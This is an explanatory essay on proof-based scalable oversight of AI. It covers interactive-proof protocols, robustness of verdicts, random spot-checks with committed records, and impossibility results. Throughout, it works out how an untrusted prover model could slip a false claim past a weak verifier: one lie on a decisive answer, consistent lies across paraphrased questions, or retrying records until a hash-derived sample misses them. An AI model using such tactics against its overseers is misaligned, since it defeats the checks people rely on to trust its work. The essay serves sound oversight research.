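# Testing proof-based oversight of AI: which real tasks are robust enough to check cheaply

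## Checking work that is too large to redo

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people could not repeat, or could repeat only with too much time or money. One approach borrows from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that dates from the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted party tries to convince a weak party that a statement is true, and the weak party tests the claim with questions, some chosen at random. In AI oversight, the powerful party is a model and the weak one is a person, or a program that takes little computing power and acts for a person. The theory offers mathematical guarantees that a false claim will rarely get through, but these hold only under certain conditions, and researchers know little so far about which real tasks meet them.

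*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced the field's standard example, a language model that drafts a legal contract. Only human judgment (in the worst case a court's) can settle what a passage of a contract means, and companies and governments have lost millions of dollars over misplaced commas. A developer who trains a model to write contracts therefore needs to know that every passage is right. But an expert would have to read the whole document to produce one training label. Suppose, for illustration, that the verdict on one long contract depends on 5,000 small judgments, such as whether clause 212 contradicts a definition on page 3. The problem is to find how few of these judgments a person could make and still trust the verdict.

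The prover is the AI system that claims the contract is sound and has to support that claim. The verifier accepts or rejects the claim, and can be a person or a program that takes little compute to run. An oversight protocol is the fixed set of rules for their exchange. A judgment query is one question to the expert. In the theory it is called an oracle query, where an oracle is any source that returns answers without showing how it reached them. The procedure is the agreed computation that turns all the answers into one verdict. For the contract, it might be as simple as "pass if every answer is favorable", though in general later questions can depend on earlier answers.

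*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives two similar examples. In the first, an AI system drafts a fitness-for-duty assessment from an employee's medical records. The checking procedure takes the records and the conclusion, asks a physician, who serves as the oracle, the necessary medical questions, and accepts the conclusion if the answers support it. In the second, the oracle is a laboratory test on a candidate drug.

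Both the prover and the verifier can consult the oracle. In practice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the prover model predicts what a human would answer from what it has learned in training, while the verifier has to ask a person. The human labor in a protocol is therefore measured by the number of queries the verifier makes, and the prover can work through all 5,000 questions without using any human time.

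Two properties define a working protocol. Completeness means that an honest prover with a correct claim convinces the verifier; *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) requires this to happen with certainty. Soundness with error δ means that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does. Independent repetitions reduce this error. If δ is 1/3, the verifier accepts a false claim in all 20 of 20 runs with probability at most about one in 3.5 billion, though each run requires new judgment queries. Soundness attracts safety researchers because the guarantee does not depend on assumptions about the model's motives or usual behavior.

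Classical interactive proofs allow the honest prover unlimited computing time, which makes them impractical when the prover is a model running on real hardware. A *doubly efficient* protocol limits both the prover and the verifier. As Chen and colleagues define it, the honest prover runs in polynomial time (the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible"), while the verifier runs in time nearly proportional to the length of the input and makes far fewer oracle queries than the procedure itself would. The prover's time limit applies only if it is honest. In the strongest version of soundness, a cheating prover fails even with unlimited computing time.

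### Human judgment as a black box

Interactive proof theory already has strong results about what weak verifiers can check. IP = PSPACE gives a single-prover interactive proof for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. The PCP theorem lets a prover encode a solution so that a verifier can test it by reading three bits of the encoding. Neither theorem covers contracts, so how to check them remains an open question.

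The prover and verifier first rewrite the computation as arithmetic. "x and y" becomes x·y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas match the logic when the inputs are 0 and 1, but they also work for other numbers, so the whole computation becomes a polynomial over a large finite field, a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication. A false polynomial of degree d can agree with the true one on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. If the prover lies about even one small step, the resulting polynomial is wrong almost everywhere, and the verifier can expose the lie by checking a single random point.

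At that random point, though, the verifier has to evaluate the computation on inputs such as 7,341 instead of 0s and 1s. An "and" gate can be written as a formula that has a value at such inputs. A lawyer can't give an answer there, because she answers questions written as text, and no text corresponds to a clause whose bits are 7,341 and 12. Nobody has a diagram of her judgment from which to derive a formula, either. A cleverer proof would not extend the general theorems to this case because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false once a computation may consult a black box.

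A result *relativizes* if it still holds when any oracle is added. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute as holding that an interactive-proof result must relativize to matter for AI safety. This is best read as a rule of thumb, because techniques that look inside the computation can still be used when the final check is itself a program, as it is for a mathematical proof in a formal language. The rule applies when the check ends with a person, a database or an experiment.

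### When one answer decides the verdict

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no single-prover protocol can meet this demand for every procedure while saving the verifier a substantial share of the queries. For any running time t, there are t-step procedures for which the verifier's queries must grow in proportion to t. This holds even if the two sides exchange many messages, the prover supplies a proof much longer than the computation, or the protocol uses cryptography.

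Suppose changing one expert answer can reverse a procedure's verdict, and two experts disagree only on that question, so that the claim is true with the first expert and false with the second. If the real expert is the second, a cheating prover can run the honest prover's program but substitute the first expert's answer to the disputed question. Its messages are then identical to those an honest prover would send if the first expert were the real one, and the verifier would accept those. The verifier could notice a difference only by asking the expert the disputed question, which it will almost certainly not do if it can make only a few queries. Cheating this way takes hardly any more computation than honesty, so cryptography gives no protection, because its security relies on cheating requiring a lot of computation.

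In the contract, the disputed question concerns one bad clause, which the prover records as fine while reporting everything else truthfully. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) observes that every ordinary step of such a record is still valid, so the verifier has no inconsistency to find. A person who checks 50 of the 5,000 judgments at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the false one. To catch it two times in three, she would have to check 3,334. If the false verdict instead required at least 250 wrong answers, or 5 percent of the record, 50 random checks would find at least one about 92 percent of the time.

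The theorem leaves open whether someone could check a particular contract with little work. Its proof uses a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin flips. A lawyer's judgments about neighboring clauses are surely related, and a protocol could in principle exploit that. Chen and colleagues exploit such structure for oracles that follow a low-degree polynomial, where one query is enough, but the verifier must be able to query the oracle at arbitrary points of a finite field. A standard encoding makes this possible for a database, but nothing comparable exists for a person. The theorem does establish that guaranteeing a check with little work requires some further assumption about the task, the judge or the provers.

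One way to check work that is too large to redo is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions. As long as one of them is honest and can point to the flaw in the other's case, a person has to settle only a constant number of questions, however large the work is. The other way uses a single prover and is limited to robust tasks, where a small fraction of wrong answers cannot change the verdict, so a random sample of checks is likely to catch a lie.

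Chiesa and colleagues, as well as Goldwasser and Kalai, also study a different arrangement, in which the oracle digitally signs each answer so the prover cannot alter it. This works even when the result depends on a single answer, and the verifier does not need to query the oracle. It suits databases and laboratories well. It saves little work for the contract, because the lawyer would first have to make and sign all 5,000 judgments. Later readers, such as auditors, would benefit because they could rely on her work without repeating it.

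### The open question and its premises

Debate needs an honest debater of matching ability, which is a lot to assume about systems that people supervise because they do not trust them. Single-prover protocols are appealing because they do not need this assumption. Chen and colleagues proved that such protocols exist for robust procedures, but they leave two questions to experiment: "which realistic scalable oversight tasks satisfy our robustness assumption", and whether anyone can run the protocols efficiently in practice.

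*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a working single-prover protocol in which the verifier can return the model to an earlier saved state and question it again. The researchers used a small image classifier as the judge. It guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the procedure took a majority vote over as many as 67 million guesses. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries. They present this as a proof of concept and acknowledge that, for a plain majority vote, the verifier could have sampled about as many guesses without a prover. The experiment used only images for which the vote was robust, so it cannot show how common robustness is.

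For a task like the contract, the case for efficient checking depends on four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. **The task has a fixed procedure.** In the model of Chen and colleagues the verifier holds a description of the entire computation and lacks only the resources to carry it out. Somebody must therefore write down beforehand which questions settle whether a contract is sound, and how the answers combine. Tasks that nobody knows how to do are a separate open problem on their list.

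2. **The procedure is robust.** Chen and colleagues find this natural, since people make mistakes and a verdict that a few slips could overturn would not mean much. Yet they open with the same contract example, and if every passage has to be right, one bad clause decides the matter. That is the fragile case, the one the impossibility result exploits.

3. **The judge's answers are reliable enough.** In the theorems the oracle is right by definition, and it always gives the same answer to the same question. Human evaluators have biases that can lead to systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn. It is also unclear how to measure the error rate. A reader of *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, asked how an experiment could verify it when many of the questions have no known correct answer to compare against.

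4. **The whole costs less than direct review.** A small number of judgment queries is only part of the bill, which also includes writing the procedure and running the prover. In the digit experiment the prover took about 60 times as long as simply evaluating the procedure, although the judge there was a table lookup that cost almost nothing. With a lawyer as the judge, each query that the verifier avoids is worth far more.

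## Robustness: how many wrong judgments a verdict can survive

Chen, Kalai and Xi give the second premise a precise form. Let C be the procedure, x the case it examines (a contract, say), O the judge and ℓ the number of judgment queries. Suppose first that the questions are fixed in advance, so that no answer affects a later question. An honest run then produces a record of ℓ questions with the judge's true answers. Chen and colleagues call the procedure ε-robust if nobody can change its verdict by altering at most a fraction ε of that record. Write a for the list of true answers and C(x, a) for the verdict they lead to. The condition is:

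C(x, a′) = C(x, a) for every case x and every list a′ that differs from a in at most εℓ places.

The verdict must survive the most damaging choice of answers to alter, which is the right standard when an untrusted prover writes the record and decides where to lie. "Wrong" means different from what the judge would have said, so a robust verdict can still be mistaken if the judge is mistaken. If εℓ is less than 1, the condition allows no alterations and so tests nothing. With 99 questions, ε must therefore be at least 1/99.

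A document judged by 99 yes-or-no questions might need a majority of yes answers to pass. If 66 answers are yes, 16 of them can flip to no, leaving a majority of 50, but a seventeenth flip reverses the verdict. If only 50 answers are yes, one flip reverses it. If all 99 answers must be yes (a logical AND), one flip makes even a flawless document fail.

| Rule for 99 answers | True answers | True verdict | Wrong answers the verdict survives |
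|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 66 yes | pass | 16 |
| Majority | 50 yes | pass | 0 |
| Majority | 33 yes | fail | 16 |
| All must be yes | 99 yes | pass | 0 |
| All must be yes | 98 yes | fail | 0 |
| All must be yes | 89 yes | fail | 9 |
| Number of yes answers must be odd | any | either | 0 |

### When one answer changes the later questions

In many procedures, later questions depend on earlier answers. A lawyer who decides that a contract is a consumer contract will then ask about consumer law. If someone alters that first answer, the later questions change too, so it makes little sense to compare the altered record with the original line by line.

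Chen and colleagues therefore count errors stage by stage. They alter some of the true answers to the first-stage questions, then work out which questions the procedure would ask next given the altered answers. They take the judge's true answers to those new questions, alter some of these as well, and continue to the last stage. The resulting record is ε-close to the true one if the alterations total at most εℓ across all stages. The procedure is ε-robust if every ε-close record leads to the true verdict, again for every case.

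Guan and colleagues state the same idea formally. Let w be any list of ℓ answers, and let qⱼ(w) be the procedure's question at step j when its earlier answers come from w. The errors in w are the steps j at which wⱼ ≠ O(qⱼ(w)). So an answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question it was given to, whether or not an honest run would have asked that question. These are also the errors a spot check can find, because the judge answers a random sample of the recorded questions again.

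An example with three stages shows how much an early answer can matter. The first question is whether a contract is a consumer contract. The second, whose wording depends on the first answer, is whether an exemption in the relevant law applies. The last stage has 97 questions, one per clause, under the rules selected by the first two answers. The contract passes if most of the 97 answers are favorable. Suppose it is a consumer contract and only 10 of its clauses are acceptable under consumer law. It should fail, and the last stage on its own would still give that verdict even if 38 of its answers were wrong.

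The prover, however, records that this is not a consumer contract and answers every later question truthfully. Under commercial law 90 of the 97 clauses are acceptable, so the contract passes. Nearly every line of the record may differ from an honest run, but only one answer is false. A single wrong answer can therefore change the procedure's verdict, and a lawyer who rechecks 20 of the 99 answers at random will find the false one only about a fifth of the time.

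The same thing happens in elections that eliminate candidates one after another. A change in an early round can elect someone else with fewer votes than it would take to change the last round, which is the obvious measure of closeness that *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) describes. Computing the smallest number of votes that would change who is elected is infeasible in general for a Senate count. A lopsided last round is therefore poor evidence that an adaptive procedure is robust.

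### Every case has to pass

Majority voting does not meet the definition of robustness, although it seems robust, because the definition covers every case x. If people apply a procedure to thousands of documents, sooner or later one document will get 50 yes answers and 49 no answers. That single document makes the procedure fragile, however clear the others are.

Like majority voting, any rule for a fixed list of questions that passes some patterns of answers and fails others has patterns where one wrong answer reverses the verdict. If we change the answers in a passing pattern one at a time until it matches a failing one, some single change must reverse the verdict, so the patterns just before and after that change tolerate no errors. The rule can be robust only if the judge's true answers never form such a pattern on any case the procedure may receive. Robustness therefore depends on the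 rule, the judge and the range of cases together.

Guan and colleagues' digit experiment avoids the difficulty by narrowing the range of cases. They build the image and the random six-pixel views of it into the procedure, so a different image counts as a different procedure and the only inputs are the ten candidate digits. For each digit, they calculate how many of the judge's answers would have to change to reverse the verdict. If the smallest of these ten numbers is m, then m − 1 changes can never reverse a verdict, and the procedure is robust for every input with ε = (m − 1)/ℓ.

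This satisfies the definition, but only some images are robust enough. Guan and colleagues kept the first 50 for which the vote was correct and ε was at least 1/8, and the median ε among them was between 0.30 and 0.32. In a majority vote, ε is roughly the distance between the winning share and one half, so the classifier must have recognized the digit in about 81 percent of the views of a typical selected image. Its success rate over random views in general was 59.4 percent. An image at that average would have had an ε of about 0.09, too low to be selected.

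### The margin of a single case

Guan and colleagues also define robustness for one input at a time, and their guarantee requires only the input at hand to be robust. The margin of a case is the largest fraction of answers that can be wrong without changing the verdict. It is 16/99, or about 16 percent, for the document with 66 yes answers, and zero for the one with 50. A procedure is ε-robust exactly when every case has a margin of at least ε, so its robustness is the smallest margin of any case. In practice, the spread of margins across real cases is more informative. A majority rule has little or no margin only near a tie, while an odd-or-even rule has a margin of zero in every case, much like the procedures behind the impossibility result of Barbara and colleagues.

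Researchers who study elections use almost the same quantity. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) defines the margin of victory as the smallest number of votes that must change to change the outcome. For a 66–33 vote that is 17, one more than the number of errors the result survives. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) objects that this worst-case measure is the same whether only one particular voter could have tipped the result or many could have. This objection matters if the concern is honest miscounting, but much less if a capable prover is looking for the one answer that would tip the result.

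Some tasks produce many verdicts at once. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports, for each law on a list, whether the company has violated it. Their definition requires the entire output to stay the same, so the report's margin is that of its most borderline entry. A report with thirty-nine clear answers and one close call is therefore fragile. Submitting each law as a separate claim with its own procedure would be better, because a close call about one law wouldn't count against the rest.

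### Only false claims need a margin

Chen and colleagues use robustness only to prove soundness, which concerns false claims. Suppose the true verdict on a case is "fail" and the prover claims "pass". Because the procedure is robust, every record within ε of the true one also leads to "fail". A record that supports the prover's claim must therefore contain more than a fraction ε of wrong answers, and random checks will probably hit one of them. Completeness does not depend on robustness, because when the claim is true, an honest prover submits the true record, which passes every check however close the verdict was.

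When the prover only ever argues for "pass", the definition is therefore stricter than the guarantee requires. Only cases that should fail need a margin of at least ε, so the verdict on a case that should pass can depend on a single answer. Election auditors use the same asymmetry. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* points out that in a simple election they can disregard errors that favored the losing candidate, because correcting them would not change the outcome.

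The weaker condition helps with tasks where defective work always has many defects. If every defective contract had at least ten defective clauses out of 99, a prover would need at least ten lies to pass one off as sound, and it wouldn't matter that a flawless contract could fail over one mistaken answer. But a contract can have exactly one defective clause, in which case a single lie is enough, so the contract example doesn't meet even the weaker condition.

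The opposite claim, that a contract does contain a bad clause, is much easier to check. The prover can point to the clause, and a lawyer has to read only that clause, so no robustness is needed. In the company records example, a prover that alleges a violation can often cite the passage that shows it, but a prover that denies one may be hiding a single passage among hundreds of pages. False accusations and false denials both do harm there, but fragility is a problem only when checking a denial.

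### Sending close cases to full review

Under a majority rule, a document with 49 yes answers out of 99 would still pass if the prover lied about just one answer. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* notes that when an election is close, officials can recount or audit the votes, or collect more of them. A verifier can't simply do the same, because it doesn't know the true tally and a dishonest prover has no reason to report a close one.

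The verifier can require more than a bare majority of yes answers before it relies on random checks. Suppose it requires at least 60 in the prover's record, and has a lawyer answer all 99 questions when the record has 50 to 59. A document that deserves to fail has at most 49 true yes answers, so a record with 60 or more must contain at least 11 lies. Checking 20 of the 99 answers at random would find at least one lie about 93 percent of the time.

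The new threshold also has close cases, since one lie can lift a document from 59 to 60. But that document has a true majority and should pass under the original rule, so the lie's only harm is that the document skips a review. The new rule protects against false claims in every case, including near-ties, even though the majority procedure itself remains fragile.

The lawyer's workload depends on how many documents fall in the band. If a tenth of them went to full review and the rest to random checks, the lawyer would make about 28 judgments per document on average instead of 99. If half went to full review, the average would be about 60. A wider band reduces the number of checks on each document outside it but sends more documents to full review. One commenter on *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests settling such trade-offs by raising ε until it begins to get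 in the way of the work, then lowering it a little. The commenter concedes that this "isn't amazing", and the number of lies a verdict can withstand would then depend on what is practical rather than on the danger.

The remedy also works only if scores above the threshold are possible. A majority of 99 needs at least 50 yes answers, which leaves 49 possible higher scores. When all 99 answers must be yes, the verifier can't require a higher score, and a single lie can still give a document with one defect a perfect score.

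### Whether human-judged tasks ought to be robust

Chen and colleagues expect robustness where people are the judges, because a verdict that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. Arithmetic partly supports this. If a lawyer makes 5,000 judgments about a flawless contract, with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of getting each one wrong, and every answer must be favorable, the contract will fail about 39 percent of the time. If the chance of a mistake is 1 in 100, practically no flawless contract will pass. Requiring every raw human answer to be favorable therefore gives a nearly worthless verdict, so some protection against mistakes is necessary.

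Protection against honest mistakes, however, is a weaker property than ε-robustness, because honest mistakes fall on both sides and largely cancel, while a prover's lies all push the same way. For example, if the correct answer is yes on 2,450 of 5,000 judgments, the correct majority verdict is "fail". A judge who is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently on each question, makes about 50 mistakes, which typically shift the yes count by only about 7, so the verdict is almost certain to stand. A prover could reverse it by lying about 51 of the no answers, which is also about 1 percent of the judgments.

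A low general error rate also does not show that few of the answers in a given record are wrong. Chen and colleagues count errors among the questions that the procedure asks. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns that the questions trained debaters end up asking people can be very different from those people normally receive. People might be wrong on only a tiny fraction of normal questions while a protocol draws most of its questions from that fraction. A reader of the post offers an extreme analogy, in which the judge is a device that reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the device may be wrong about a small fraction of all programs, it can be wrong in every answer that bears on the program under dispute.

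The main difficulty with the argument is that it concerns how people should design verdicts, and for some tasks, including the contract, a single fact should decide the verdict. One recorded allergy, for example, can rule out a drug for a patient whose file is otherwise unremarkable. In such cases, a verdict that ignored the decisive item because it was only one among thousands would be meaningless.

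Institutions that handle such tasks usually try to make each judgment more reliable, for example with a second reader or an appeal. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. Redundancy does reduce ordinary mistakes. But if three lawyers judge every question about the contract and the majority decides each one, a prover can hide a bad clause with two false answers out of 15,000, a smaller fraction than the one in 5,000 needed with a single lawyer.

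## A protocol with one prover and random checks of its judgments

For robust procedures, Chen and colleagues build several protocols in which the judge rechecks a random sample of the prover's answers. The simplest relies on cryptography, needs 2/ε judgment queries, and works even when later questions depend on earlier answers.

Suppose a car maker wants to know whether most of 10,000 customer complaints are about the brakes. An engineer could read each complaint and answer yes or no, and the procedure would count the answers. But the engineer only has time to read a few hundred. An AI system that has read all the complaints claims that most of them are about the brakes.

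1. The prover runs the whole procedure and writes down every question together with the judge's answer.
2. It sends the verifier a commitment to this record, a short fingerprint that fixes every entry.
3. It gives a succinct argument that it knows a record matching the fingerprint, and that the procedure, when fed the recorded answers, asks exactly the recorded questions and accepts.
4. The verifier draws 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, with evidence that they belong to the committed record, and the judge answers each of those questions afresh. The verifier rejects the claim if any answer differs.

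The commitment is the root of a hash tree. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same string. The prover hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string, the root, is left. To reveal entry 4,817 later, it sends the entry and one neighboring string from each level of the tree, or 14 strings for 10,000 entries. The verifier recomputes the path up to the root, which would be different if the entry had been altered.

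The verifier must draw the sample after it has received the root. A prover that knew the sample beforehand would answer those questions truthfully and lie elsewhere. *Uncheatable grid computing* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2004) addresses a similar problem in distributed computing, where a supervisor wants to check whether a participant evaluated a function on all the assigned inputs or skipped some. There too, the participant commits to its results before the supervisor draws the sample.

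The third step is needed because a sample shows only that the revealed answers are right for the questions attached to them. A dishonest prover could fill the record with 10,000 copies of one question whose true answer is yes, and it would pass every check. It could also record 4,900 honest yes answers and falsely announce a majority. The succinct argument, for which Chen and colleagues use a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, rules out both tricks. Such arguments normally fail for computations that query a black box, but they work here because the prover treats the judge's answers as ordinary data, so the statement it proves doesn't involve querying the judge.

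The prover also has to show that it *knows* a suitable record. Proving only that one exists would establish almost nothing, because the root is much shorter than the record, so a vast number of possible records share any given root, and some of them will lead the procedure to accept. An argument of knowledge comes with a method for extracting the record from any prover that succeeds, by running the prover repeatedly from the same point. The security proof uses this method to show that the prover was bound to one particular record before it saw the sample.

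### How many checks are enough

If the prover's claim is false, more than a fraction ε of its recorded answers are wrong. A randomly drawn entry is then correct with probability below 1 − ε, and q independent draws all miss the wrong answers with probability below (1 − ε)^q. Because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε),

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e^(−2) ≈ 0.135.

The prover could also try to break the cryptography, but with limited computing power its chance of success is negligible. Chen and colleagues calculate a soundness error of about 13.5 percent and round it up to 1/2.

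If 4,900 of the 10,000 complaints are really about the brakes, the prover needs 101 lies to reach a majority of 5,001, so ε is 1 percent. With 200 checks, the engineer would miss every lie about 13 percent of the time, which is too often for most purposes. To reduce that chance to δ, she needs about ln(1/δ)/ε checks, or about 690 for δ = 0.1 percent.

| Robustness ε | Checks for at most a 13.5% chance of a miss | Checks for at most a 0.1% chance |
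|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 66 |
| 5% | 40 | 135 |
| 1% | 200 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 6,905 |

The formula does not include the total number of judgments, so with ten million complaints and the same ε, the engineer would still answer about 690 questions. Audits of stored data use the same arithmetic. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues consider a client who keeps a file of 10,000 blocks on an untrusted server. If the server has corrupted 1 percent of the blocks, checking 460 at random detects the corruption with more than 99 percent probability, and the number of checks stays the same for a larger file.

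The engineer's workload stays constant as the task grows only if ε does too. If ε is one percent, overturning the verdict on a task with ten million judgments takes 100,000 lies. For many tasks, the number of lies needed probably grows more slowly than the task, or not at all. If ten lies are enough, the engineer has to recheck about half of the record for a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the record has 10,000 entries or a million.

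The arithmetic also assumes a judge who never changes her mind, because the verifier treats a single mismatch as proof of a lie. And the verifier has to draw the sample live. Cryptographers often remove the interaction from a protocol by computing the "random" choices from a hash of the prover's own message, but here that would let a dishonest prover try false records in private until the computed sample missed every lie. At 690 checks, that would take about a thousand attempts. To withstand 2^80 attempts at ε = 1 percent, the sample would need about 5,500 judgments.

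### Redundancy works if the prover cannot recognize the copies

Storage audits face the same difficulty with small lies, since one altered bit can ruin an encrypted file and a random check will almost never find it. Ateniese and colleagues solve this by encoding the file with an error-correcting code before the server receives it. The client can then repair small damage, while damage too great to repair affects so many blocks that the checks find it. With reasonable settings, this reduces the chance of a successful attack from 10^(−2) to 10^(−10). The method requires the client to have the file at the start, so it can't be applied to the engineer's 10,000 judgments, which don't exist until she makes them.

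Chen and colleagues suggest asking the judge the same question in several ways and taking the majority answer. Agarwal, Alamati and colleagues, in *On Black-Box Verifiable Outsourcing*, explain how this kind of repetition can fail. They study a client who sends a server a batch of n inputs and wants every result to be correct, using only a few evaluations of her own. Even if she checks all but one of the results, a server that falsifies one at random escapes detection with probability 1/n. Repeating each input does not help by itself, because the server may recognize copies of the same input and falsify all of them.

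Their solution is to disguise the inputs. For some functions, a client can replace an input with random-looking ones and work out the result she wants from theirs. If f(xy) = f(x)·f(y), for example, she can pick a random r, ask for f(x·r) and f(1/r), and multiply the two results. In the simplest case, where each disguise is a single random input, the client disguises every input many times, shuffles everything, checks a small sample and takes a majority vote for each original input. A server that falsifies many results will fail the check. If it falsifies only a few, it cannot aim them all at the same input, so the correct results outvote them. When a disguise consists of several inputs, as with x·r and 1/r, the server could combine them to recover x, so the client encrypts each one in a way that lets the server compute on it without seeing it.

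This would suit the legal contract, but a disguised question would have to look like a random question about law while its answer still revealed whether clause 212 contradicts page 3. Nobody has a way to produce such questions. If the model were asked three paraphrases of the same question, a capable one would surely notice that they concern the same clause, and could lie consistently about all three. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that no scheme of this type works for every function, so the disguise has to rely on special structure in the function.

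### Provers with unlimited computing power

A prover with unlimited computing power could find two records with the same root and choose between them after seeing the sample. For this case, Chen and colleagues give a construction that uses interactive proofs of proximity instead of hashing. In these proofs, the verifier reads only a few entries of a long string and is only required to reject strings that are far from every acceptable one. Robustness guarantees that the string is that far from acceptable whenever the claim is false.

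When the procedure's questions are fixed in advance, the case and the judge determine the true record before the prover does anything, so the prover does not have to commit to it. The prover and verifier exchange messages, and the verifier then names the entries of the record it wants to read. The prover supplies them, and the judge confirms the answers. The prover then gives a separate interactive proof that these are the procedure's questions for this case.

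Adaptive queries make this harder. In a two-stage procedure, a proof of proximity about the first stage shows only that the second-stage questions follow from *some* record close to the true first-stage record. Many records are that close, and they may lead to different second-stage questions, so the prover could pick whichever record suited it after learning which entries the verifier requested.

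To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have the prover start by sending a checksum of each stage's questions and answers. The prover computes each checksum with a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code. Many records can share a checksum, but two different records within a certain distance of the same string cannot, however much computing power the prover has. The verifier then works backward. One proof of proximity covers the verdict, the next covers the questions the verifier sampled from the last stage, and so on back to the first stage, where the questions depend only on the case itself.

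This extra security requires a good deal of communication. For ℓ questions of m bits each, Chen and colleagues suggest a checksum of 4εℓ·m·log ℓ bits per stage. With 10,000 judgments and ε = 1 percent, that is about half the length of the complete record, and at ε = 5 percent it is longer than the record. They were studying how the communication grows and did not tune the constants, but for a task of this size the prover might as well send the record itself.

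The table compares their four results. D is the length of the longest chain of steps in the procedure, d the number of stages, n the length of the case, and 2^(−σ) the soundness error. The figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, except in the third and fourth entries for judgment queries.

| Questions | Secure against | Judgment queries | Rounds | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Any prover | σ/ε | D | Robust procedure |
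| Adaptive | Any prover | σd/ε | dD | Robust procedure |
| Adaptive | Provers with limited computing power | 2/ε (for an error near 13.5%) | Constant | Robust procedure |
| Adaptive | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | log n | Judge follows a low-degree polynomial |

### A single query to a judge that follows a polynomial

The one-query protocol requires only a judge whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point. It does not require robustness. Barbara and colleagues' impossibility result relies on pairs of judges who disagree on very few questions. As they point out, different low-degree polynomials differ at a large fraction of points, so their technique does not seem to apply.

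Chen, Chiesa and Spooner describe an earlier method for reducing many queries to one in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*. For example, suppose a judge answers question x with x², using arithmetic modulo 101, and the verifier must check the answers to questions 3 and 5. The line g(t) = 3 + 2t passes through both questions, at t = 0 and t = 1. An honest prover sends the judge's answers along the whole line as one polynomial, (3 + 2t)² = 9 + 12t + 4t². Its values at 0 and 1 are the correct answers, 9 and 25.

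To claim 26 for the second answer, a prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 9 + 12t + 5t². The verifier picks a random t and asks the judge one question, the value of g(t). Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/101. A real protocol would use a field large enough to make this probability negligible.

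Chen, Kalai and Xi apply the idea to a whole procedure. The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial G and all the answers in another, F, and commits to both. It then proves by a succinct argument that the procedure accepts on those questions and answers. The verifier chooses a random point u and asks the judge once whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). A single false answer makes F the wrong polynomial. For a procedure of a billion steps, a judge of degree 1,000 and a field of 2^128 elements, the check would miss the false answer with probability below one in 10^26.

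It is hard to find someone who can answer G(u), because u is a random element of the field and almost never a question that the procedure asks. A database operator could answer it after preparing the data with a standard encoding, which extends the table to a polynomial that matches it at every real address. At a random point, the polynomial's value is a weighted sum of all the entries, so one query might require the operator to read the entire database, and the verifier has to trust the operator. The prover also needs many such values to construct F.

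Chen, Chiesa and Spooner suggest using a trusted party or a tamper-resistant device as the oracle, the source of answers in the cryptographic setting they study. They also consider converting an ordinary hash function into a polynomial, and find that the degree would be about 2 to the power of the function's depth. Widely used hash functions have depths from 25 to about 3,000, so even the lowest degree would be over 33 million. Being able to write the oracle as a program therefore doesn't guarantee a polynomial of a low enough degree to be practical.

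A person cannot answer such a question. Chen and colleagues hope to extend the method to judges that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which suggests training a polynomial to imitate the engineer. But the single query would then go to the polynomial, and the guarantee would cover its judgments instead of the engineer's. Anyone who has the polynomial's parameters could also write them into the procedure and use an ordinary succinct argument, without any oracle. The robust protocols are therefore the relevant ones for tasks that end with human judgment.

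### What the proof adds to a plain audit

In the complaints example, the verifier doesn't need the cryptography. The prover sends all 10,000 yes-or-no answers, which take 1,250 bytes. A laptop runs the procedure on them and confirms that it ends in "pass". The engineer then rechecks about 690 answers drawn at random. Sending all the answers commits the prover to them at least as firmly as a hash tree would, and running the procedure on the laptop replaces the succinct argument.

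The checks let a false claim through with the same probability as before. The guarantee is stronger in one respect, since it holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. It also carries over to adaptive queries, because the laptop can work out the next question from the recorded answers. With adaptive queries, however, the judge must be willing to answer questions that rest on a false premise. If the prover has misclassified a consumer contract as commercial, a lawyer who draws a later entry has to judge the clause under commercial law. A separate check of the first answer would have to catch the mistake.

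The prover's record saves work even without cryptography. If the engineer had no record, she would have to estimate the share of brake complaints from a random sample. Telling 49 percent from 51 percent with a 0.1 percent chance of error would take about 24,000 judgments for a very large collection and about 7,000 for the collection of 10,000. Checking a record takes about 690. Estimating a share within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² judgments, while finding a lie in a record takes on the order of 1/ε.

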